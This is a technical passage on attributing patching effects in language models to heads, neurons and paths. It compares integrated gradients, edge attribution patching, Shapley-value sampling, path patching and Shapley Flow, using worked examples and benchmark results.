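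| Method | Error, first layer | Error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Neuron integrated gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 |
| Gradient × difference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The errors are mean absolute errors on the output for the top class, relative to the average over all classes. Integration did no better than multiplying a single gradient by the activation difference, which is attribution patching with a black image as the corrupted input. Using ten times as many steps didn't help, so coarse steps don't explain this. DeepLIFT, which passes differences backwards using rules specific to each layer type, did much better in the second layer, although its credits depend on how the network computes its output.

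Any complete method is likely to make errors, partly because a neuron's credit includes a share of its interactions with neurons that stay untouched. The experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from this. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the near tie, because a single gradient can miss a large effect when the network saturates. Integration took 564 seconds for ten steps, compared with 14 for the gradient, though they note that better batching would narrow the gap.

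### Finding circuits

EAP-IG has worked better for finding circuits, where the scores only need to rank the right edges near the top. Hanna and colleagues compared it with plain edge attribution patching (EAP) and with actual patching of each edge on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For each method, they built circuits of various sizes, corrupted every edge outside the circuit, and measured faithfulness, the fraction of the performance gap between the corrupted and clean runs that the circuit preserved.

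EAP-IG's gains depended on the task. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low. EAP-IG found that edge. On naming a capital's country, EAP-IG was more faithful by at least 0.2 at every circuit size, and on greater-than by about 0.1 at small sizes. On IOI, it did not improve on EAP. Both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits from actual patching passed 0.8.

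Better estimates of the single effects don't fully explain the gains. The linear correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the patching results was above 0.8 on every task, higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the patching ranking. Its advantage was in roughly the top 50 edges.

Blended inputs also allow the use of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output distribution is from the original. Plain attribution patching can't use this metric because it takes the gradient at the clean run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore zero too. At a blended input the gradient is generally not zero. With this metric, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges for naming a word's category, while EAP's circuit of the same size was only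 about half as faithful.

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG-inputs performed best on average among MIB's baseline methods. The benchmark has two scores. One is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which rewards finding components that help. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards matching the full model, including the components that hurt. The table shows the second score for some settings. Zero is best, and random circuits score about 0.7.

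| Model and task | Actual edge patching | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2 2B, IOI | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

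In Qwen-2.5, circuits built from measured single effects were far worse than those built from EAP-IG's estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the slow patching runs used too few examples, or that the effects of ablating edges separately poorly predict the effect of ablating many together. The second explanation would be a reason to prefer scores that include a share of the interactions. However, a method that learns which edges to remove by considering many at once didn't perform best either.

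On a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, EAP-IG-activations identified the true edges best, with an AUROC of 0.81 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). EAP-IG-inputs reached 0.71, slightly less than plain EAP's 0.73.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries in a late-2025 competition run on MIB added to the basic scores, notably by combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects. The leading method of 2026 then learned a ranking instead of computing one from gradients. EAP-IG remains in common use, but the circuits it finds may not be very specific to the task. In Li and Subramani's experiments with heads and MLPs, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points.

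### Cost against multi-step correction

Zhang and Wang compared integrated gradients with their multi-step correction, which uses both slope and curvature at each step. Both methods estimated single effects, moving one head at a time. Five steps of the correction take ten backward passes per head, the same number as integrated gradients with ten points. With ten passes each, the two methods were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was slightly better on the other two. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, the errors on the top five heads were 2.97% and 3.30%.

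They also report that on IOI in Pythia-410M, the correction had a lower error with ten passes (18.03%) than integrated gradients had with 35 (18.47%). This is weak evidence that the correction is better, because integrated gradients had an error of only 17.26% with ten passes. More steps should bring integrated gradients closer to the exact effect, so something other than the number of steps seems to limit its accuracy there.

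The difference looks much larger in big models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so computing ten gradients per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task, while they report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single-step correction in models of this size or larger. But they attribute the saving to processing all the heads together, and multiplying by the joint shift adds half of every cross term.

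Integrated gradients can also move all the heads in a layer together, which gives the straight-line credits. With ten points in each of Llama's 32 layers, this takes 320 backward passes per prompt. Blending the inputs instead takes only ten for the whole model. Zhang and Wang's own timings show little difference between batched methods. On 100 examples in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG took 4.9 seconds to score every edge, and the five-step correction took 4.5 seconds.

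Isolating each edge may still be worth the extra computation for finding a circuit. With isolated scores, the five-step correction beat EAP-IG on both MIB measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had a much larger area under the faithfulness curve, 3.29 against 2.15.

### States the model never produces

Mueller and colleagues point out an advantage of patching with activations from another prompt: each component only takes values it would have on a real input. Integrated gradients loses this advantage between the endpoints, because a point on the straight line between two of a head's outputs may be one that no prompt produces. Interpolating between the prompts' embeddings instead keeps the activations consistent with one another, since the network computes them all from one input. But that input contains vectors such as the midpoint between the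 embeddings of "John" and "Mary", which is not the embedding of any name.

For image models, Lundstrom and colleagues cite the related objection that a plain black or white baseline is unlike anything in the training data, and the proposal to use real training images instead. Using a corrupted prompt as the baseline already avoids this problem at the endpoint, but the points between the baseline and the original input are still artificial.

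These artificial points can determine the split. In the example, let h₂ = xᵖ for any positive p, with h₁ = x as before. Both components are still 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run, so p doesn't affect the result of any patching experiment. But conductance gives h₁ a score of 1/(p + 1) and h₂ a score of p/(p + 1), so h₂ gets almost all the credit when p is large and h₁ gets almost all of it when p is near zero. The split depends entirely on how quickly h₂ responds to inputs that no text could contain. The sum of the EAP-IG scores also depends on p, falling from just under 3/2 when p is near zero to just above 1/2 when p is large. The straight line always gives 1/2 each, but only because it ignores how the network gets from one state to the other.

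An alternative from Hanna and colleagues, which uses no artificial states, averages the gradients from the corrupted and clean runs and multiplies the average by the endpoint difference. For parallel components and a quadratic metric, this equals the straight-line credit because the gradients change at a constant rate along the line. For a + 2b + 4ab, the gradient for a is 1 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run, so a scores 3. The gradients for b are 2 and 6, so b scores 4. With higher powers, the scores may not sum to the joint effect. For a²b, they are 1 and 1/2, although the joint effect is 1.

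This average found circuits nearly as well as five-step EAP-IG, which beat it on only one of the six tasks, subject-verb agreement. Hanna and colleagues suggest two reasons why EAP-IG needs so few steps, when integrated gradients on inputs usually takes 20 to 300. Choosing edges may not require an accurate integral, or the clean and corrupted activations may be close together, which would keep the artificial points near real ones.

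## Shapley values for heads and neurons

A component's Shapley value is its average effect over all orders in which the components can be switched. Computing it requires only experiments in which every component has either its clean or its corrupted output. With more than a few components there are too many of these experiments to run, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Patching as a game

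The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should divide what they earn together. Game theorists call a group of players a coalition and write v(S) for what coalition S could earn alone. In the patching version, the players are the n components in N, and S is the set of components that a researcher leaves clean while corrupting the others. If Y(T) is again the metric of the clean run with the components in T noised, then

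v(S) = Y(N∖S) − Y(N)

The empty coalition earns 0, and the coalition of all components earns the joint effect. Component i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions with |S| members. The formula averages the effect of adding i over all coalitions of each size, then averages those results over the n possible sizes, from 0 to n − 1.

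For a + 2b + 4ab, the coalition values are v(∅) = 0, v({A}) = 1, v({B}) = 2 and v({A, B}) = 7. Adding A raises the value by 1 from the empty coalition and by 5 from {B}, so A's Shapley value is the average, 3. Adding B raises the value by 2 from the empty coalition and by 6 from {A}, so B's Shapley value is 4.

A player can also be a whole group of heads, such as the 26 heads of the IOI circuit or the other 118. In the knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the circuit had a noising effect of 4.75, the other heads had 1.44, and the two groups together had 3.68. Knocking out the circuit after the other heads therefore adds 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, and knocking out the other heads after the circuit adds 3.68 − 4.75 = −1.07. The circuit's Shapley value is the average of 2.24 and 4.75, about 3.50. The other heads' value is the average of −1.07 and 1.44, about 0.18. The two values add up to 3.68,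 but the 0.18 averages a clear benefit from the other heads when the circuit is intact and a clear harm when it is knocked out.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) describes three choices that define an attribution score: the behaviour to explain, how to remove a component, and how to weight the results when combining them. The Shapley formula determines the weights but leaves the other two choices open.

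In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) estimated Shapley values for sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 small. The values divided the output of a separate classifier that reads sentiment from those features, rather than the model's own output. They then increased each of 116 features and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With a small neural network as the classifier, the magnitudes of the Shapley values and the measured effects had a rank correlation of only 0.279. For the signed values, the correlation was −0.157 and not statistically significant. Shapley values, integrated gradients and a single-gradient score agreed much better with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The classifier may rely on information that the model doesn't use, so the experiment is weak evidence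 about Shapley values of a patching metric. It does show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them matches the effects of interventions.

### The two ends of the average

Denoising head A and noising every head except A both leave A as the only clean head, but the MLPs process different tokens in the two experiments. Noising and denoising therefore usually define different games, each with its own total effect to divide among the heads.

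The games match if everything outside N gets the same treatment in both. One way is to make the bypass a player too, so that the players include everything that differs between the two runs. Another is to run the rest of the model on the same prompt throughout and fix each component in N at either its saved clean output or its saved corrupted output. The list of clean components then fully determines the state, so cleaning S gives the same result as corrupting the rest of N.

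In such a game, denoising i alone measures v({i}) − v(∅), the effect of adding i to the empty coalition, and noising i alone measures v(N) − v(N∖{i}), the effect of adding i to all the other components. Each has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value. With two components, these are the only coalitions i can join, so the Shapley value is the average of the denoising and noising effects. With 144 heads, the two effects have a combined weight of 2/144, or about 1.4%, and the remaining weight is on coalitions that one-at-a-time patching never tests.

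Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, derive the weight of 1/n for leave-one-out scores, their term for the effect of removing one player from the full set. They conclude that these scores cannot be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. This is too strong, because in an additively separable metric, adding player i has the same effect on every coalition, so its leave-one-out score equals its Shapley value. The two differ exactly when i's average effect on the smaller coalitions differs from its effect on the largest one.

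### Sampling the orders

The usual way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling:

1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Start with all of them corrupted and restore them one at a time in that order.
3. Credit each component with the change it causes.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

Sarpong and Commey note that this estimate is unbiased. The credits from each order sum to the joint effect, so their averages do too, however few orders one samples. Sampling error can therefore move credit between components without changing the total.

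After m orders, the standard error of a component's estimate is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of its effect across orders. In a + 2b + 4ab, A's effect is 1 or 5 with equal probability, so s is 2 and 100 orders give a standard error of 0.2. Halving the standard error takes four times as many orders.

To guarantee a certain accuracy in advance, one needs a limit on how much the effects can vary. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives guarantees from either the range or the variance of a player's effects, and points out that the same orders can serve all players. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. If r is the range of v, its proof implies that every estimate is within ε of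 the true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ (2r²/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

orders. The table shows the cost of an error of at most 5% of r with 95% probability. Each order takes n − 1 new runs, because the fully corrupted and fully clean states are the same every time.

| Components | Orders | Runs per pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 144 heads (GPT-2 small) | 6,900 | 1 million |
| 1,024 heads (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8,500 | 8.7 million |
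| 17,216 filters (Inception-v3, an image classifier) | 10,800 | 185 million |

The number of orders grows slowly with n, but each order gets longer. An estimate with an error of 5% would also be useless for most neurons, whose shares are far smaller than that. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and most components have effects that vary much less than r, so a few hundred orders may be enough to measure the important heads.

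Pairing each order with its reverse can greatly reduce sampling error. If components interact only in pairs, a component's measured effect includes its interaction with another component only in the order where it comes after the other. Averaging the two orders therefore counts half of each interaction, which gives the component's exact Shapley value. For 144 heads, this would take 286 runs plus the two endpoints. Interactions among three or more heads bring back some sampling error.

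An alternative called KernelSHAP fits a weighted regression to the results of randomly chosen coalitions. In a test with ten players, *Shapley Values* (2025) found that paired orders gave smaller errors per sample than paired KernelSHAP. But a KernelSHAP pair takes only two model evaluations, so KernelSHAP was the better choice when running the model took most of the compute. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and reports more accurate estimates than either method.

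### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used this approach on large image classifiers. Their players were filters, units that each detect one pattern anywhere in the image. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and v(S) was usually the network's accuracy with only the filters in S active. The values therefore describe each filter's contribution to performance on a dataset, not to the difference between two runs that patching measures.

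Two shortcuts made the calculation feasible. The first is truncation. The algorithm removes filters in a random order, and once accuracy falls below a threshold, it counts the effects of all remaining filters as zero. The second is adaptive sampling. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to identify the top 100 filters, so they kept sampling only those whose confidence interval still included the 100th-largest value.

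In SqueezeNet, which has 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the adaptive method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The Shapley values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Truncation gave roughly another tenfold saving.

In Inception-v3, removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values, out of 17,216, lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy. The values therefore identify important filters well, but these experiments don't test whether a filter with twice the value of another should get twice the credit.

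Truncation is riskier for a logit difference than for accuracy. A classifier without most of its filters guesses nearly at random, and restoring one filter hardly helps. But name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.575 when it is the only clean component in the model, so truncation would skip that head's largest effect. If a + 2b + 4ab is truncated when only one head is still clean, counting the skipped effects as zero gives credits of 2.5 and 3, which sum to 5.5 instead of the total effect of 7. Leaving the skipped effects out of the average gives 5 and 6, which are the noising effects.

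*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) treats each attention and feed-forward layer as a player. The paper acknowledges that leaving out some effects overestimates the Shapley values, but states that the ranking remains accurate. That holds only if the omitted effects are small. The paper also removes at most four layers at a time, so it tests only coalitions close to the intact model.

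### Heads and experts in language models

*Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applied truncation and adaptive sampling to attention heads in multilingual transformers. Across all pruning levels, removing heads in order of their Shapley values performed on average 0.6 points better than using a gradient-based ranking and 5.8 points better than removing heads at random. The lead over the gradient-based ranking was largest, at 12.2 points, with 44% of the model left. The gradient-based ranking did better once more than 80% of the heads were gone, but by then neither pruned model scored far above chance.

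In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) applied the same procedure to all 144 heads in each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on 67 grammatical constructions. They stopped sampling a head once they were 90% confident of the sign of its value. Removing just the top 10 heads for a construction reduced accuracy considerably. Because the stopping rule allows an error almost as large as the value itself, these scores aren't precise enough to show that one head accounts for a third of a behaviour.

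Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, whose layers each have eight alternative MLPs and send every token through two of them. Sampling 1,000 orders took just under nine days on one GPU. They estimated the values on simple arithmetic tasks, then tested them by removing experts and measuring accuracy on school maths problems. Removing the 70 lowest-value experts reduced accuracy about as much as removing a single high-value expert, and removing the top 40 brought accuracy to zero. Dixit and colleagues point out that individual values don't show whether two units have overlapping functions.

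Finding the important heads takes far less computation than dividing the effect among them. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates random sets of heads and assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects add up. It searched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B for those that matter most in maths, using 300 evaluations. Going through the same heads one at a time in a single random order would take 1,023 evaluations. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which models interactions, performed about as well with 500 evaluations but searched only 96 heads.

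### Queries, keys and values

With only three players, one can calculate the Shapley values exactly. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single attention head's contribution among its query, key and value channels. Each channel can use activations from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which makes eight coalitions. The query's share is

φ_Q = ⅓[v(Q) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(QK) − v(K)] + ⅙[v(QV) − v(V)] + ⅓[v(QKV) − v(KV)]

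The weights reflect the six possible orders. Q comes first in two of them, second in two, and last in two. The formulas for the key and the value have the same form.

Suppose a head's contribution is the product of three numbers, one each for the query, key and value channels. The query and key numbers go from 1 to 2, and the value number goes from 0 to 1. The product is 0 if the value number doesn't change, 1 if only the value number changes, 2 if one of the other two also changes, and 4 if all three change. The Shapley values are then 5/6 each for the query and key and 7/3 for the value. Freezing the attention weight at its clean level, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their attribution graphs, would assign all 4 to the value channel.

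Saurez and colleagues found that, in the IOI task, the name movers' credit went mainly to their queries and the S-inhibition heads' credit went mainly to their keys. The result for the name movers fits the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, because the S-inhibition heads write at the last position, where the name movers form their queries.

Here v measures how closely the head's output aligns with a direction that separates the two answers, so the split doesn't divide a patching effect. Saurez and colleagues obtain this direction by running the model on each answer token alone. Measuring alignment makes the calculation fast but ignores how later layers respond to the head. Using a patched logit difference for v would still take only eight coalitions, but the later layers would have to run for each one.

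### Moving in stages

The Shapley value moves each component all the way in a single step. One can instead move all the components part of the way, divide the resulting change by the Shapley value, and continue from there. For a²b, with A and B both going from 0 to 1, two equal stages give these credits:

| Stage | Change in metric | A's effect if first, if second | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
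| (0, 0) to (½, ½) | 1/8 | 0, 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| (½, ½) to (1, 1) | 7/8 | 3/8, 3/4 | 9/16 | 5/16 |
| Total | 1 | | 5/8 | 3/8 |

With one stage, A and B each get their ordinary Shapley value of 1/2. With K stages, A's credit is 2/3 − 1/(6K²), which is 0.665 for ten stages. As K grows, A's credit approaches its integrated-gradients credit of 2/3, and B's approaches 1/3.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe interleaving small steps as a game in which each step is a separate player. This approaches the same limit, but with ten steps it gives A only 0.65. Stages converge faster because neither component can get more than one step ahead of the other.

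The number of stages therefore determines how much weight the blended states get. Changing it also tests whether the metric is multilinear plus separable. If it is, integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree within every stage, so the total doesn't depend on K. For a + 2b + 4ab, any number of stages gives 3 and 4. If two stages give different credits from one, beyond sampling error, the metric doesn't have this form and the choice of method matters. The test takes roughly three times as many runs as the one-stage estimate alone, since the two-stage estimate takes twice as many.

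### Mixed states, baselines and backups

Halfway through patching GPT-2 small's 144 heads in a random order, 72 heads have outputs from one prompt and 72 from the other. Probably no real prompt produces this state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with activations that normally lie within a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Some deviations from normal activations are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others may activate pathways that the model never uses on real text, and a Shapley value would include their effects.

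Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Even a single patch creates a mixed state, so a claim about what patching does to the model is a claim about mixed states. But the Shapley value gives nearly all its weight to states that are much more mixed, so it is less reliable as an account of how the model normally works.

One could avoid mixed states by defining v(S) as an average over real examples that share the values of the features in S. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this breaks the dummy axiom. In their example, the function is y² and ignores x, but x and y are related in the data, so each gets a credit of about 11.25, half the total. A head that does nothing could likewise get credit because its activity correlates with that of a head that matters. For dividing a patching effect, this seems worse than using some artificial states.

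Shapley values also depend on the baseline. Ghorbani and Zou replaced outputs with their averages, Dixit and colleagues set them to zero, and patching replaces them with outputs from a corrupted prompt. The same component may get a different value under each baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this flexibility useful. To explain a refused loan, for example, one can choose a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age, which the applicant cannot change, gets no credit. If no baseline is clearly best, one can average the values over several, which preserves additivity and the dummy axiom.

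Redundant heads raise a harder problem. If either of two heads can keep the metric at 4, each gets 2, even if only one of them contributed in the clean run. Real backup heads raise a similar problem. In a game between head 10.2 and the group of name movers, with everything else left clean, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements give head 10.2 a value of 0.18, the average of its effects with the name movers intact (0.05) and ablated (0.31). That is more than three times its effect in the intact model. Head 11.2 gets only −0.06, although its effect is substantial in both conditions (−0.36 and +0.24).

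Giving credit for spare capacity makes sense when a researcher wants to know what the network could do without. But no rule based only on the value function v can identify which of two interchangeable heads produced the effect, because v is the same in either case. That requires other evidence, such as what each head wrote to the residual stream in the clean run.

*MinShap* (2026), a Shapley-based framework for redundant features, discusses treating heads, MLPs or whole circuits as players. It assumes that if restoring a component adds nothing to a coalition, it will add nothing to a larger one. An AND gate breaks this assumption, and induction head 5.5 nearly does, because it has almost no effect until the rest of the model is clean. *MinShap* notes that strong redundancy and nonlinear interactions can violate the assumption.

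Permutation sampling provides more information than the final average. Two independent heads that each contribute 2 have an effect of 2 in every order, whereas each of two redundant heads has an effect of 4 when restored first and 0 when restored second, which also averages to 2. Reporting each head's average effect by coalition size would distinguish these cases without additional runs.

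## Components that feed into one another

Cost-sharing theory treats users' demands as independent, so one department can make more phone calls without changing how many another makes. Heads in the same layer also meet this condition. But a later layer's head takes earlier heads' outputs as part of its input, so patching an early head can also change the later head's output. The credit each head gets then depends on whether the researcher allows that change.

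The simplest case is the earlier chain, in which head B copies head A and the metric equals B's output. Both outputs are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, so noising either head lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The two single effects sum to 2, but noising both heads together lowers the metric by only 1. In the IOI circuit, this kind of dependence appears as negative pair terms between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed into them.

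### Recomputing or clamping

Computing a Shapley value requires the metric for every combination of clean and corrupted heads, including the one where A is corrupted and B is clean. In a chain, this combination has two possible meanings. If "B is clean" means only that B is unpatched, then B recomputes its output from A's corrupted one, and the metric is 0. If the researcher clamps B, forcing it to keep its saved clean output, the metric is 1.

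With recomputing, the metric is 1 only when both heads are unpatched, as in an AND gate, so the Shapley value gives each head 1/2. With clamping, the metric depends only on B's output, so A gets 0 by the dummy axiom and B gets 1. The table adds a second metric, 2a + 3b, in which A also writes directly to the output and the joint effect is 5.

| Rule | Credits for b (A, B) | Credits for 2a + 3b (A, B) |
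|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 1, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Shapley value, B recomputes | 1/2, 1/2 | 3.5, 1.5 |
| Shapley value, B clamped | 0, 1 | 2, 3 |

Both metrics are additively separable in a and b, so every path method gives the same credits in the last row. The Shapley credits in the other row differ because recomputing defines a different game, not because of curvature.

Kadu and colleagues point out a parallel with causal mediation analysis. Patching A and letting B recompute measures A's total effect, including the part that travels through B. Clamping B measures A's controlled direct effect, which is its effect with B held at a chosen level. The level matters when the two heads interact. If the metric is ab, A has a direct effect of 1 with b held at 1 and none with b held at 0.

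If B recomputes, the noising and denoising games can also give different credits. For example, if the metric is ab and B still copies A, noising either head in the clean run lowers the metric to 0, so the Shapley value gives each head 1/2. In the corrupted run, restoring A also restores B and raises the metric to 1, while restoring B alone leaves it at 0, so the Shapley value gives A 1 and B 0. With clamping, each head gets 1/2 in both games.

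Clamping B and letting it recompute can also miss different interactions. Suppose the metric includes the term (a − 1)(b − 1). Patching A with B clamped at its clean value of 1 leaves this term at 0, and so does patching B alone. If B recomputes, setting A to 0 also sets B to 0, and the term becomes 1. Other terms show up only with clamping. In the 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues examined, whether the later layer was clamped made little difference along the one direction they measured, which separates the two answer tokens. Moving the earlier layer by one standard deviation typically moved the later layer by only about 0.04 standard deviations. The later layer could still have changed in other directions.

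Recomputing is the natural choice for predicting what happens when someone disables a head, since the rest of the model will respond. Clamping is suited to measuring what a head contributes apart from its influence on the other heads in the set. It can give almost no credit to a head that starts a signal if later heads in the set deliver that signal to the output.

### Cuts through the network

Crediting connections instead of components avoids choosing between A and B. In the metric 2a + 3b, the connection from A to the output carries 2, and the connections from A to B and from B to the output each carry 3. These sum to 8 because the effect that passes through B is counted twice. But the two connections leaving A sum to 5, as do the two that reach the output.

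Each of these pairs is a cut. A cut divides the network into an upstream part containing the input and a downstream part containing the output, and consists of the connections (edges) from the first to the second, with no edges leading back. Every route from input to output crosses the cut, so the values on its edges determine the output. A researcher can therefore treat these values as separate inputs to the downstream part, and any complete rule will give them credits that sum to the joint effect.

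Even if the credits at every cut sum to the full effect, the credits over the whole network may not. In a chain of ten copies, each head passes on the full effect, so adding their credits gives ten times the total. In 2a + 3b, 60% of the effect passes through B and 100% passes through A, but these percentages overlap, so they can't be added as shares of one total.

The cut should include residual connections. The edge from A to the output skips B's layer through the residual stream. If the researcher leaves this edge out, the credits at B's layer sum to only 3, and rescaling them to 5 would credit B with an effect that never passed through it. For the same reason, the heads of a single layer do not form a cut by themselves.

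The final residual stream is a convenient place to make the cut, because Ferrando and colleagues split each logit there into terms that account for all of it once a term for the original token embedding is added. But these terms cover only direct effects. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ranks components by what they write to the output, and notes that this ranking omits any component that acts only through later ones. In the chain, it would omit A. The paper recovers such components by recursively tracing the sources of each contribution.

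Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found a similar restriction for attention flow, a method that treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow through them. They proved that the flow leaving each position is its Shapley value if all the players are in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. If the players were in different layers, their flows would no longer sum to the total. Because the payoff is the amount of flow, not a logit difference, the result doesn't show how to divide a patching effect.

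### Path patching

Path patching measures how much of an effect travels along a chosen route. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose a sender head and one or more receivers, then followed three steps:

1. Run both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted output, while freezing the other heads at their clean outputs. Record the values the receivers would take if they recomputed.
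3. Run the clean prompt again with those recorded values in the receivers, and let everything after them recompute.

The procedure holds the heads between sender and receiver fixed but lets the heads after the receiver change. The second step recomputes MLPs and normalisation layers, so a "direct" connection in the IOI circuit may run through MLPs. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, the researcher uses the final residual stream as the receiver.

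Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network as a tree in which every path has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ with residual connections, the output is

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are copies of the same prompt. Replacing only x₃ with the corrupted prompt tests the path through both layers. Layer f₀ then sends a corrupted value to f₁ and a clean one directly to the output. In most causal experiments a variable cannot take two values at once, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that standard interventions cannot isolate a path when such a variable, called a recanting witness, lies on both that path and a bypass. A researcher with access to the network can simply compute f₀ twice.

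Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. In that account, an induction head's query and value come directly from the tokens, and its key comes from a previous-token head. When they patched every other path into the two induction heads, the account explained only 28.2% of the heads' effect on the loss. They raised this to 48.6%, mostly by adding paths through first-layer heads that attend from a token to itself.

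Testing the query, key and value paths separately left 51.3%, 46.7% and 35.9% unexplained. These figures sum to 133.9%, but patching all three sets of paths together left 71.8% unexplained. This is only weak evidence that the paths interact. The figures average absolute changes in loss, so changes in opposite directions can cancel when the patches are combined, even if the paths are independent.

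The effects of separate paths do not always add up to the total effect. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) gives an example in which the metric is the product ab and B copies A. The total effect is 1, but restoring only the direct path from A gives 1 × 0 = 0, and restoring only the path through B gives 0 × 1 = 0. Noising either path alone has an effect of 1, so those two effects sum to 2. Dividing the effect among paths therefore raises the same problem as dividing it among parallel heads.

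There are also far more paths than heads. In each block of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip the attention layer, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 choices per block and about 10¹⁷ paths through all 12 blocks, even ignoring token positions and the difference between queries, keys and values.

### Shapley values on a graph

Several methods extend the Shapley value from separate players to a graph of components. They were designed mainly for causally related variables, such as age and blood pressure in a model that predicts survival. In a transformer, they would assign each edge the share of the effect that it carries.

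*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) treats an edge as a channel for messages. Until an edge is switched on, its receiver uses the sender's corrupted value. The method follows each message to the output before sending another. When the output changes, every edge on the route gets credit for the change. The method then averages these credits over the orders in which each component can send its messages.

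They proved that this is the only method that satisfies four axioms:

- The credits on every cut sum to the total effect.
- The credits are linear in the metric.
- An edge that never changes the output gets zero.
- An edge gets the same credit whichever cut one uses to calculate it.

The credit entering a component therefore equals the credit leaving it. The last axiom also explains the order of the messages, because if a component's messages could be interleaved with others, showing more detail downstream could change the credits upstream.

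This order affects the split. Suppose B copies A, C and D both copy B, and the metric is the product acd of the outputs of A, C and D, with every output going from 0 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value gives each of the three edges into the output 1/3. Shapley Flow always delivers the messages through C and D one after the other, because both come from B. The direct message from A therefore arrives last half the time, and the last message is the one that raises the metric from 0 to 1, so A's edge gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each.

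Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, introduced another method, the recursive Shapley value. It first divides the total effect among the sources. It then divides each component's credit among its outgoing edges, according to how much credit the component would have received with only some of those edges active. Singal and Michailidis proved that only this method satisfies conservation of credit at every component, linearity, zero credit for redundant edges, and equal credit for outgoing edges with interchangeable effects. In their product example, the direct and indirect paths each get 1/2.

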